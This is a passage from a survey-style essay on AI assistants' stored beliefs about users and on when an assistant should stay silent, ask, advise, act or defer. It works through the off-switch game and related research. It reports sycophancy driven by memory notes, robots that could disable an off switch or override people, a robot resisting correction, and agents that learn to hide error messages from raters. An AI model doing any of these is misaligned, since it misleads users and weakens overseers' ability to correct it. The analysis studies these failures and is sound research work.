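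In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues tracked the guesses that models stored in user profiles. GPT-5.5's memory held an average of 18.5 inferred attributes per person after the first round of conversation and 125 after the eighth. In the second round, it recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one person. The entry remained after that person described, in the seventh round, visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The pilot involved only two invented people, and the researchers had instructed the models to preserve earlier entries, which partly explains the growth. That instruction is a weaker excuse for keeping an entry the user had just contradicted.

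MirageBench measures unsupported claims, but no one actually received those claims. A wrong guess about someone's apartment is usually funny or mildly irritating, but it matters more if the assistant stores the guess and later uses it to decide what the person can afford.

### When a stored belief changes later answers

An accurate memory of what a user said can still mislead an assistant if the user was wrong. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user defends a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral principle that would justify something most people consider wrong. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the whole earlier conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly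 without any history switched to the user's wrong answer.

For GPT-5.2, the results were:

| Earlier conversation supplied as | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The effect was small on science and medicine but very large on moral questions, where it also appeared in other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full history to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. Bensal and colleagues chose dilemmas on which people broadly agree, and they asked what was right rather than what the user thought. Respecting the user's moral views, which many people might want from an assistant, would therefore not answer the question.

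The main cause appears to be how the notes are made. A memory system compresses a long conversation into a few short statements, which tend to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's objection. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the user's moral principle or argued against it. The notes did preserve users' own retractions. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

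Stored beliefs could also help. When the user had been right and the model initially wrong, the notes led it to the right answer in 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. This fits what Shapira and colleagues found about single conversations, where useful updating and sycophancy went together. A memory system that ignored users' opinions would lose the useful corrections as well as the harmful ones. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts, either by including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes or by summarising the whole exchange.

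Even a true and harmless memory can distort the answer to an unrelated question. Suppose a chatbot remembers that a user failed her exams as a teenager. Years later she asks about a recurring headache, and it suggests that she may be putting herself under pressure to succeed. The chatbot has inferred her state of mind from an old fact and taught her nothing about headaches. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, call this cross-domain leakage. In some of the worst cases they found, memories of education and formative experiences appeared in answers about health.

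Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 such questions, and on another 200 where a stored belief or trait might make the model agree with the user. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search. The results do show that the failures are easy to provoke in nearly every model.

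Another 100 questions required a memory to answer well, so a model could not get a perfect record by ignoring everything it had stored. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two sets, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this one, so a developer's choice between them would depend on whether they looked at the failures or the benefits.

Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each item in a memory as stated by the user, inferred by the system from something specific, or produced by the system without evidence. The care robot would then store "forgets her tablets" as a guess about the woman with the pill box rather than a fact, along with the morning on which she closed the lid. Whoever updated her prescription could see which conclusions no longer had any support.

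## Choosing between staying silent, asking, advising and acting

A robot that stores "forgets her tablets" as a guess still has to do something when the woman closes the lid. Suppose it gives a probability p that she has a false belief. If she has one, stepping in is better than silence by an amount B. If she doesn't, stepping in is worse than silence by an amount C. Silence counts as 0, so:

value of acting = pB − (1 − p)C

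Intervening does more good than harm on average only if p, the probability that the intervention is needed, is above C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of a needed intervention and C is the harm of a needless one. If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is five times the benefit, the threshold rises to 0.83. The break-even point for Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive robot arm was about the same.

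### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He gave a value to each of the four combinations of whether the software acts and whether the user has a certain goal. B is how much better acting is than not acting when the user has the goal, and C is how much better not acting is than acting when the user doesn't. Horvitz wrote about goals, but the arithmetic is the same for false beliefs.

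The threshold depends on the situation. Someone concentrating on another task loses more from an unwanted window, which raises C. A bigger screen lowers C because the window covers less of what the user is looking at. A user in a hurry suffers more from not getting help, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

Horvitz's test system, LookOut, estimated the probability that a user would want to schedule something after opening an email. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked whether the user wanted help when it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week, since Horvitz preferred software to do less but get it right. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. It also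 waited before offering anything, and waited longer after long messages because people took more time to read them before turning to their calendars.

*The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, 1998) describes prototypes that estimated both what help a user needed and whether the user would mind an interruption. They became the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97, the animated helper best remembered for its paperclip version, Clippy. According to Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project*, the product kept the probabilistic models for interpreting users' requests but used much simpler rules to decide when to pop up with a tip. Horvitz's team feared that the simpler rules would distract people. Their own design had a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more", and small windows that went away if the user ignored them.

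Horvitz is not a neutral source, but if his account is right, Clippy's reputation is evidence against using simple rules to decide when to interrupt people. We can learn little from it about thresholds based on the consequences of interrupting, because the product didn't use them for its tips.

### When a question is worth its cost

Now suppose the robot can also ask a question that costs c, in time and annoyance, and always settles the matter. If the false belief is real, the robot then steps in and gains B. If it is not, the robot does nothing further. So:

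value of asking = pB − c

Asking is better than silence if pB is greater than c, which means p > c/B. Asking is better than acting if (1 − p)C is greater than c, which means p < 1 − c/C. The robot should therefore ask when p is between c/B and 1 − c/C.

For the pill box, let B = 10, C = 15 and c = 3. These numbers are invented, like the probabilities. "Acting" here means firmly telling the woman that she has forgotten her tablet. If the robot couldn't ask, it would act when the probability was above 0.6. Since it can ask, it stays silent below 0.3, asks between 0.3 and 0.8, and acts above 0.8.

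| Option | Value when the probability of forgetfulness is 0.49 | Value calculated by the robot that leaves out the changed prescription (0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Act | −2.8 | 6.7 |

The robot that allows for the possibility that its record is out of date asks. The other robot acts and expects to gain 6.7, but the true expected value of its action is −2.8.

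Leaving out an explanation can also distort C. The figure of 15 is an average over two mistakes: reminding a woman whose doctor has stopped the drug, and reminding one who was going to take it later. A robot that can't represent the first mistake would treat nagging as the worst it could do. If it put C at 1, it would act at any probability above 0.09, and it would never ask, because a question would count as worse than the mistake.

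A question can be too much of a burden to be worth asking at any probability. This happens when c is above BC/(B + C), the value at which the two thresholds meet, which is 6 in this example. At c = 5, the robot asks only when the probability is between 0.50 and 0.67, so at 0.49 it stays silent.

The calculation also looks only one morning ahead. If the woman keeps closing the box in the same way, the probability of forgetfulness falls to 0.18 by the third morning. A robot that hadn't asked by then would fall silent, and the withdrawn drug would stay on its list. One question on the first morning would have corrected the list permanently. The robot should also count any later uses of an answer, which lowers the probability at which asking becomes worthwhile.

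### What to ask

Few questions settle the matter completely. If the robot asks "Did you take your tablet?", a woman who wrongly thinks she has taken it will say yes, and a robot that takes the answer at face value won't remind her. If her doctor has stopped the drug, or she means to take it later, she will truthfully say no, and a robot that hears only yes or no will remind her. It therefore reminds her only when it shouldn't. With the numbers above, asking this question and acting on the answer has a value of −3 − 0.51 × 15, or about −10.7, which is far worse than reminding her without asking.

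Suppose a robot asks a woman whether she has taken her tablet, and she says yes, although it saw her close the pill box without taking one. The robot could do better by treating her answer as a report of what she believes. But she may have taken a tablet from another packet before the robot came in, in which case her answer is true.

By asking for a reason, the robot allows that either of them could be wrong. It could say, "I have a morning tablet on your list, and it's still in the box. Is there a reason?" If she replies that Dr Patel stopped it in May, the robot learns that its list is out of date. If she says she had it with her coffee, they can look at the box together and see that Tuesday's tablet is still there. If she says she'll take it after lunch, neither of them was mistaken.

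Language models don't reliably find questions whose answers would change what they should do on their own. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), they tend to ask safe, generic questions that yield little information. The paper proposes scoring a question by how far its answer shifts the model's probability towards the user's true goal. This penalises "Is there anything else I should know?", but it can still reward a question whose answer wouldn't affect the model's decision. For example, if a model is deciding whether to remind someone to take her tablets, asking whether she takes them with water or juice might remove a lot of uncertainty without helping it decide.

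*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) scores a question by how much its answer is likely to improve the assistant's next action. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. For each possible meaning, REVOIR simulates the user's answer, updates the weights, and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the best question, after subtracting a penalty for asking, scores higher than the best immediate action.

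In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied users' preferences at a rate of 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than a version that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked less often at higher reasoning effort, so letting a model think for longer does not replace making it compare the options. Language models played the users in these tests and presumably answered more patiently than people do.

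*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule did as well as or better than confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task. Its advantage was largest when asking a question carried a high penalty.

### Help that is easy to refuse

Besides staying silent, asking a question or firmly correcting the person, most assistants can give a hint, or give advice and leave the decision to the person. Gentler help usually does less good, because the person may not notice it, but it also does less harm if it is wrong.

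| What the robot does | How she can refuse | B | C | Better than silence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pill box open beside her | Ignore it | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Says "Your chart from March lists a morning tablet" | Say that the chart is out of date | 8 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Says "You have forgotten your tablet" | Argue with the robot | 10 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Crushes the tablet into her porridge | She can't | 10 | 63 | 0.86 |

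The robot can calculate each option's value at its current probability and pick the highest. With these numbers and a penalty of 3 for asking, it does nothing below 0.20, leaves the box open from 0.20 to 0.40, asks from 0.40 to 0.67, mentions the chart from 0.67 to 0.83, and tells her she has forgotten above 0.83. It still asks at 0.49, but at 0.25, where it would otherwise have stayed silent, it now helps by leaving the box open.

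The values of C in the last two rows differ only in whether anyone can stop the mistake. Suppose a needless intervention always causes 3 units of irritation, and a withdrawn drug causes 60 units of harm if she swallows it. Let r be the chance that someone catches the mistake in time. Then:

C = 3 + (1 − r) × 60

If she would object to the reminder four times out of five, r is 0.8 and C is 15. If she doesn't know that the tablet is in her breakfast, r is 0 and C is 63. The drug is equally dangerous in both cases, but the threshold for acting rises from 0.60 to 0.86. If the robot can ask a question, it should do so first at any probability below 0.95, so even the robot with the bad model, at 0.87, would ask. A high C for anything irreversible therefore gives some protection against errors in the model that its designer hasn't noticed. The formula leaves out the wrong of medicating her in secret,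 which a probability above 0.95 would not excuse.

The same reasoning can favour acting without asking. If the person sees the result at once and can correct it as easily as they could answer a question, C is no bigger than c and asking is never better than acting. When the simulated users in REVOIR's question-answering test could easily correct an answer, the system often found no benefit in asking first. Similarly, an assistant that sorts photographs into albums might as well sort them and offer an "undo" button. This only works if the person notices the mistake. Someone who wrongly believes she has taken her tablet may not correct a robot that agrees with her.

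### Asking when several readings remain plausible

All these thresholds require a probability, and a language model's stated confidence may be unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a method that needs only a set of past cases with known answers. KnowNo deals with what an instruction means, so its errors concern goals rather than beliefs.

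Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

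The researchers set the cutoff using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. They run the model on about 400 example situations and record the score it gives the correct option each time. If they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, they set the cutoff low enough that the correct option would have met it in slightly more than 85% of the examples. An overconfident model gets a lower cutoff because it gave some correct options very low scores, so the robot asks more often. For example, if the cutoff is 0.25 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both meet the cutoff and the robot asks.

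Ren and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen success rate on new situations that resemble the examples, however bad the model's scores are. In their experiments, their method needed 10% to 24% less human help than other methods. The proof assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is reasonable when the robot asks which bowl they want but not when it asks whether they have taken a tablet. If the examples contain no outdated prescriptions, the guarantee doesn't cover them, although the "not listed" option at least gives the robot a way to represent one.

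KnowNo also doesn't consider how serious each mistake would be. If two options remain, it asks for help, whether the wrong choice could start a fire or just bring someone the wrong mug. A designer can require a higher success rate for dangerous tasks, but has to set it separately for each kind of task.

### Estimating need and acceptance separately

A person can need help and not want it, or accept help they don't need. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system that estimates the two separately. It first estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer. It then offers help only if:

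P(accept) ≥ C / (C + P(need) × B)

Here C is the loss from a false alarm and B the loss from a miss. If the need is certain, the right-hand side is the basic threshold, C/(B + C), which is 0.60 with the pill-box values. When the probability of need falls to 0.49, the required probability of acceptance rises to 0.75.

When the estimate is close to the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases, PRISM has the model reason longer before deciding. In one comparison, this reduced false alarms from 28.9% of offers to 21.2%, while reasoning longer about every case reduced them only to 24.8%.

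Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded sequences of people's activity in coding, writing and daily life. Of PRISM's offers to help, 22.9% were false alarms, compared with 50.2% for an earlier system, and both systems caught nearly every occasion when help was wanted. A panel of three language models decided which offers counted as wanted. On a sample of 229 events, the panel agreed with the majority of seven human volunteers 89% of the time. When human experts judged PRISM's offers instead, 25.9% counted as false alarms.

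One reason not to copy the formula unchanged is that it penalises an offer only when the user rejects it. A woman who usually does as the robot tells her might have a 90% chance of accepting a reminder, well above the 0.75 threshold, so the robot would remind her. If her doctor has stopped the drug, her obedience makes the reminder dangerous, yet the formula treats it as a reason to remind her. PRISM's results show a milder version of this problem. When the gate used only the probability of acceptance, 62.5% of offers were false alarms, because users often accept help that comes at the wrong time. For medicines, the robot should penalise every needless intervention, including those the person accepts.

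The formula also failed when the probability estimates were poor. Before Fu and colleagues trained their model to estimate need and acceptance, a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92% of the occasions when help was wanted, while the threshold that varied with need caught 72% and produced more false alarms. According to an appendix, the reported results, or at least the paper's summary score of benefits against burdens, use a threshold that rises with need, which is the opposite of the derived rule. The lower rate of false alarms after training is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't test the formula by itself.

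### Acting while several goals remain possible

Some help is useful before the assistant knows exactly what the person wants. Someone who takes two plates from a cupboard may be laying the table for two or for four, but will need forks either way. *MindZero* trains a small language model to list such possible goals, with a probability for each, and to revise the list after each observed action. A planner then uses the whole list to choose what to fetch. The assistant helps with what the likely goals have in common, as in the hindsight optimization that Javdani and colleagues used for a robot arm.

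The model can be trained without labels of people's actual goals, because it earns a reward when its proposed goals would make the observed actions likely. It could earn that reward by proposing a goal that includes every object in the kitchen, which would explain picking up any of them, so the reward also depends on how plausible the goal is. A bonus for spreading probability over several goals discourages the model from settling on one too soon.

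In a simulated household, the main agent completed tasks 19.1% faster with the best version of the assistant than it did alone. The gain fell to 10.3% when the model could propose only one goal at a time, and to 5.2% without the bonus for keeping alternatives open. So accounting for uncertainty about the goal helped considerably in itself, at least for this model. When twelve people controlled the main agent, they finished 19.7% faster with the assistant, though with so few participants the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

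An assistant also has to keep its estimate fairly steady. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced no gain because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up.

MindZero's assistance tests concern goals, and its helper moves objects without asking. That works for forks, which are easy to put back. For a tablet, the most likely explanations call for opposite actions, so asking may be the only useful thing the robot can do that fits them all.

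### Whether people tire of being asked

An assistant that asked whenever it was in doubt would soon be as unwelcome as one that was always wrong. This is a serious objection to asking, and the right response is to raise c, the penalty for asking a question. In the pill-box case, the robot stops asking once c exceeds 6. It is hard to know how large c should be for a real person. Several studies from 2026 give some idea, although they mostly examined unrequested advice rather than questions.

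In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) gave ten people with computing degrees an AI helper called PEARL for a puzzle game about parallel programming. By default, PEARL commented every time a player added a new connection to the board. At least five players minimised or abandoned it, and four complained about interruptions. One player pointed out that it commented on changes they hadn't finished making. Players rated their frustration at 56.5 out of 100 with PEARL and 43.2 with a display of other players' solutions.

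Several of the players who disliked the interruptions valued PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them. Some also complained about the content. One got a message about a piece they had already removed, and others found the advice repetitive. But PEARL had no threshold for acting and did so at every opportunity, however unlikely it was that the player was stuck. The study therefore shows how badly that policy works but isn't evidence against a more selective one.

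A more selective assistant did much better. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for smart glasses that follows a task such as making tea and displays instructions at each step. Of 20 participants, 90% found it useful and 55% found it minimally intrusive, while 20% thought the messages somewhat long or excessive. Most of that last group had done the task before. In the formula, B is small for someone who already knows the next step, and C is larger because they have to stop and read. One participant in this group wanted only a short reminder of each step, which an assistant could have given if it had estimated what each person already knew.

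Xu and colleagues also had the system check whether the user's situation had changed before it displayed anything new. This check cut perceived intrusiveness by more than half. A robot could run the same check before asking a question, and not ask about the tablet again until the woman does something her last answer doesn't explain.

The most direct evidence on whether an AI should ask questions is less encouraging. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 secondary-school students in China about AI tutors for mathematics. When they were stuck, 65.6% wanted hints, 17.5% wanted more time to think, only 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they hadn't understood, and 3.0% wanted the answer. If a tutor could detect that they were stuck, 52.4% wanted small hints first and more help later if needed, while 24.2% wanted help only on request.

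These are preferences about an imagined tutor, and a student who doesn't understand a problem may be unable to answer "What don't you understand?", so a more specific question might do better. Still, the survey supports giving a hint before asking a question when a wrong hint does little harm. It also suggests a drawback that none of the formulas include, which is that people may mind an assistant watching them more closely to lower its uncertainty more than they mind being asked. About three quarters of the students would let a tutor use their working or their common mistakes, but only 34.8% would let it monitor their attention.

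The timing of questions matters as well as their number. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking in the middle of a task as a trade-off between gaining information and interrupting the person, and cites earlier research showing that how well people do a task depends on when someone interrupts them. The robot might do better to ask about the tablet as the woman puts the box away than two minutes later, when she is on the phone.

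People also differ in how much initiative they want an assistant to take, so a designer can't use one value of c, the penalty for asking a question, for everybody. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on simulated users and then let it adapt to each person's feedback. In a study based on storyboards, 34 real participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. In tests with simulated users, the assistant's decisions about when to speak matched the wishes of users played by GPT-4.1 in 87.5% of cases, but those of users played by Llama 3.1 in only 40.4%. Estimates of c from simulated users may therefore mostly reflect the model that plays them.

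Horvitz's slider avoids the estimate by letting people set their own threshold, but a single slider can't set different thresholds for different kinds of help. Someone who moves it to "bother me less" after too many tips about making tea probably still wants the robot to ask about her tablets.

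## When doubt about a person's beliefs is a reason to defer, and when it is not

Asking about the tablet only helps if the robot will accept the answer. Suppose the woman looks at the pill box and says "Leave it". A robot that trusts her will drop the subject, but one that suspects she is confused may take her refusal as another sign of confusion and press on. The thresholds for asking were based on the assumption that her answer would settle the matter, which doesn't hold for the second robot.

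Deference means leaving the decision with the person, whether by staying silent, asking a question or giving advice that is easy to refuse. An assistant has a reason to defer when it is unsure what the person wants, but a reason not to defer when it suspects they have the facts wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this choice. The paper is concerned with powerful AI systems that might stop people from switching them off, but the model fits any assistant that can either act or wait for permission. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

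Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. If the person knows U and always picks the better option, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the same average with every negative value replaced by 0. Waiting is never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

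Suppose an action has the same invented stakes as the firm reminder, but the robot is more confident than before, giving a 0.7 probability to the outcome worth +10 and 0.3 to the one worth −15. Acting has an expected value of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. Waiting and letting the person decide has an expected value of 7, because she blocks the action in the bad case. The robot should therefore leave the choice to her even though it expects her to agree.

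Waiting brings a gain only if her decision is related to U. If the robot were switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.25, half the value of acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Doubt beyond that makes it defer more and achieve less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A care robot with no idea whether the woman wants her tablet, a cup of tea or the window open can only make proposals at random.

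The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide without her. In this model the robot defers only because the person knows something it doesn't, so a sensible step like phoning the pharmacy about a prescription could remove its reason to defer.

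### When the person may choose wrongly

Now suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability q, perhaps because she has a false belief about the situation. For simplicity, let q be the same whether the action is good or bad. Then:

value of waiting = 0.7 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.3 × q × 15 = 7 − 11.5q

Acting is still worth 2.5, so acting and deferring are worth the same when q is 4.5/11.5, or about 0.39. When q is higher, the robot does better to override her by acting without giving her the chance to refuse.

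| Chance that she chooses wrongly | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 5.85 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | −3.35 | 2.50 |

If q is 0.1 but the robot estimates 0.5, it overrides her and gets 2.5 instead of 5.85, a loss of 3.35. If q is 0.5 but the robot estimates 0.1, it waits and loses 1.25, which is a smaller loss.

Overconfidence that an action is good makes overriding a person easier to justify. The robot that left out the changed prescription put the probability that the woman had forgotten at 0.87. With the same stakes, it would override her once it put q, her chance of choosing wrongly, above 0.18 instead of 0.39. But if it believed she always chose correctly, it would gain nothing by overriding her, however confident it was, because she would allow every good action anyway. Overestimating how often people choose wrongly is therefore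 the error that most directly removes deference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a robot is certain of U, it should wait only if the person never errs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached a similar result for robots that learn a person's preferences from her choices. In 1,000 simulations, a robot saw 30 error-prone choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. The version that kept only a best estimate of her preferences never deferred, unlike three versions that also tracked their uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues also found that if communicating lowers utility at all, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never errs.

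An exaggerated q is hard to correct from experience. A robot that overrides the woman never sees what she would have chosen, so it gets no evidence that she chooses well. A stale record makes this worse. If her doctor has stopped the drug but the record still lists it, and she refuses it ten mornings in a row, the robot counts ten correct refusals as mistakes. Training can have a similar effect. The chatbots that learned to resist users' false claims also rejected valid corrections.

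### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the chance of a mistake differ between good and bad actions. They proved that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person chooses correctly in each case. In terms of what she accepts, the result is:

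value of waiting = P(good) × P(accepts if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(accepts if bad) × average loss

With the stakes above, three people who each choose wrongly 30% of the time give very different results.

| How the person errs | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Equally often with good and bad proposals | 3.55 |
| Only by refusing good proposals | 4.00 |
| Only by accepting bad proposals | 2.50 |

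The last person accepts everything, so waiting for her permission has the same value as acting without it. A designer who counts her consent as a safeguard is mistaken.

The kind of mistake matters as well. In the model of human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, people rarely get important decisions wrong:

P(accepts) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the person accepts the +10 action 88% of the time and the −15 action 5% of the time, and waiting is worth 5.95. This model of error is reasonable for inattention, since people take more care when more is at stake, but poor for false beliefs. A woman who is sure she has taken her tablet will refuse another however important it is, and what the robot tells her won't help if she doubts its word.

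If she would refuse in every case, waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 2.5, so the suspicion that she holds a false belief is a reason against deferring. But the calculation relies on the robot's estimate of 0.7, and she would also refuse every time if her doctor had stopped the drug. The robot needs some evidence from outside the record she may be contradicting before it treats her refusals as mistakes.

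Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a clearer case for not deferring, in which a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The toddler shouldn't have access to an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The same distinction matters for care robots, whose users may need physical help but be able to make their own decisions.

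Some people look mistaken when they aren't. A painkiller might ease the woman's back but make her drowsy, and she might take it only some mornings because neither comfort nor a clear head matters more to her. If the robot accepts only yes or no and assumes she has one fixed ranking, it will treat her changing answers as errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a robot with no uncertainty about its model will then never defer to her, although she is perfectly rational. Letting her say she can't rank the options restores the original result. They point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by making people choose one of two answers, which hides whether people can rank them.

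### Disobeying with an incomplete model

The best argument for letting an assistant override people is in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot uses the orders to estimate what she cares about and does whatever is best by that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else. They proved that always obeying is the best policy only if she never errs. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model does better, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

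A robot's ability to judge when to defer depends on how accurately it models the person. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose list of things the person might care about was too short obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. When the list included irrelevant extras, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

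Suppose a man tells his robot to leave the curtains open at night. The robot's model of what he wants includes only warmth and sleep, and open curtains are bad for both. The order makes no sense however the robot weighs the two, so it treats the order as a mistake and closes the curtains. But the man likes to see the street lights when he wakes up. The robot could have made sense of the order if its model had included the view, even if the model had also included a dozen things he doesn't care about.

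Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect when its list of features is too short. It uses maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences under which the person's orders were most probable. A robot using this method should nearly always obey the first order it receives, because some set of preferences would usually justify it. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that were the only order it had received. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations this worked better than the ordinary method when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

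Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that a robot using it chooses the same actions even if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is, as long as her mistakes follow the pattern of inattention. A robot that calculates the full range of possible preferences would be optimal with a perfect model, but it lacks this protection. Either robot can misread the person's preferences if she consistently holds a false belief, because her orders can all make sense for someone with different preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related result by Carey that a robot with a wrong starting assumption about a person's rationality or values can resist correction even in a framework designed to make it accept correction.

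Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. The results come from simulated people whose preferences are a weighted sum of features, so they show how the errors arise but not how often they would occur in someone's home.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code to do it. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, while the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four cases are equally likely, with these payoffs:

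| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying whether its code is legacy or modern, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, and the user answers as before. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So it can be right to act without permission even when the user reasons perfectly and wants the same thing as the assistant.

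But the assistant gains from acting alone only because it can't tell her what it has seen. If it could say "This is legacy code", she would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies.

Telling the user only part of what the assistant knows may not have the same effect as telling her all of it. In some games, letting the assistant send a slightly richer set of messages makes it defer less. Letting the user observe more for herself can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first sees only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2, and the assistant should always ask. Once she can see the full version number, the assistant should run one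 type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Less deference is an improvement here, so how often an assistant defers is a poor measure of how well it serves people.

More worryingly, giving more information to a user who infers nothing from the assistant's asking can lower the payoff, so an assistant that cared only about the outcome might have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such situations arise in practice, and their game assumes that asking carries no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one penalty for asking and another for the person's effort in checking. A request that she approves without checking incurs the first penalty for no benefit, and one that she investigates has to prevent more harm than both penalties combined.

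### Learning from people who saw only part of what happened

An assistant also has to learn U, and language models learn much of it from people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a model's work, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the raters see only part of the work.

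In one example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log, from which the agent can hide error messages. If the installation fails and the log doesn't mention the failure, a trusting user assumes the agent never attempted the installation. She minds that less than a failed attempt, so she rates this log above one that shows an error, and the agent learns to hide errors. Her preferences are fine, but she has a false belief about what happened.

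A suspicious user causes the opposite problem. She assumes the agent skipped any step that the log doesn't show, so the agent learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that when the same events always produce the same log, ordinary training that fails to produce the best behaviour leads to at least one of these problems.

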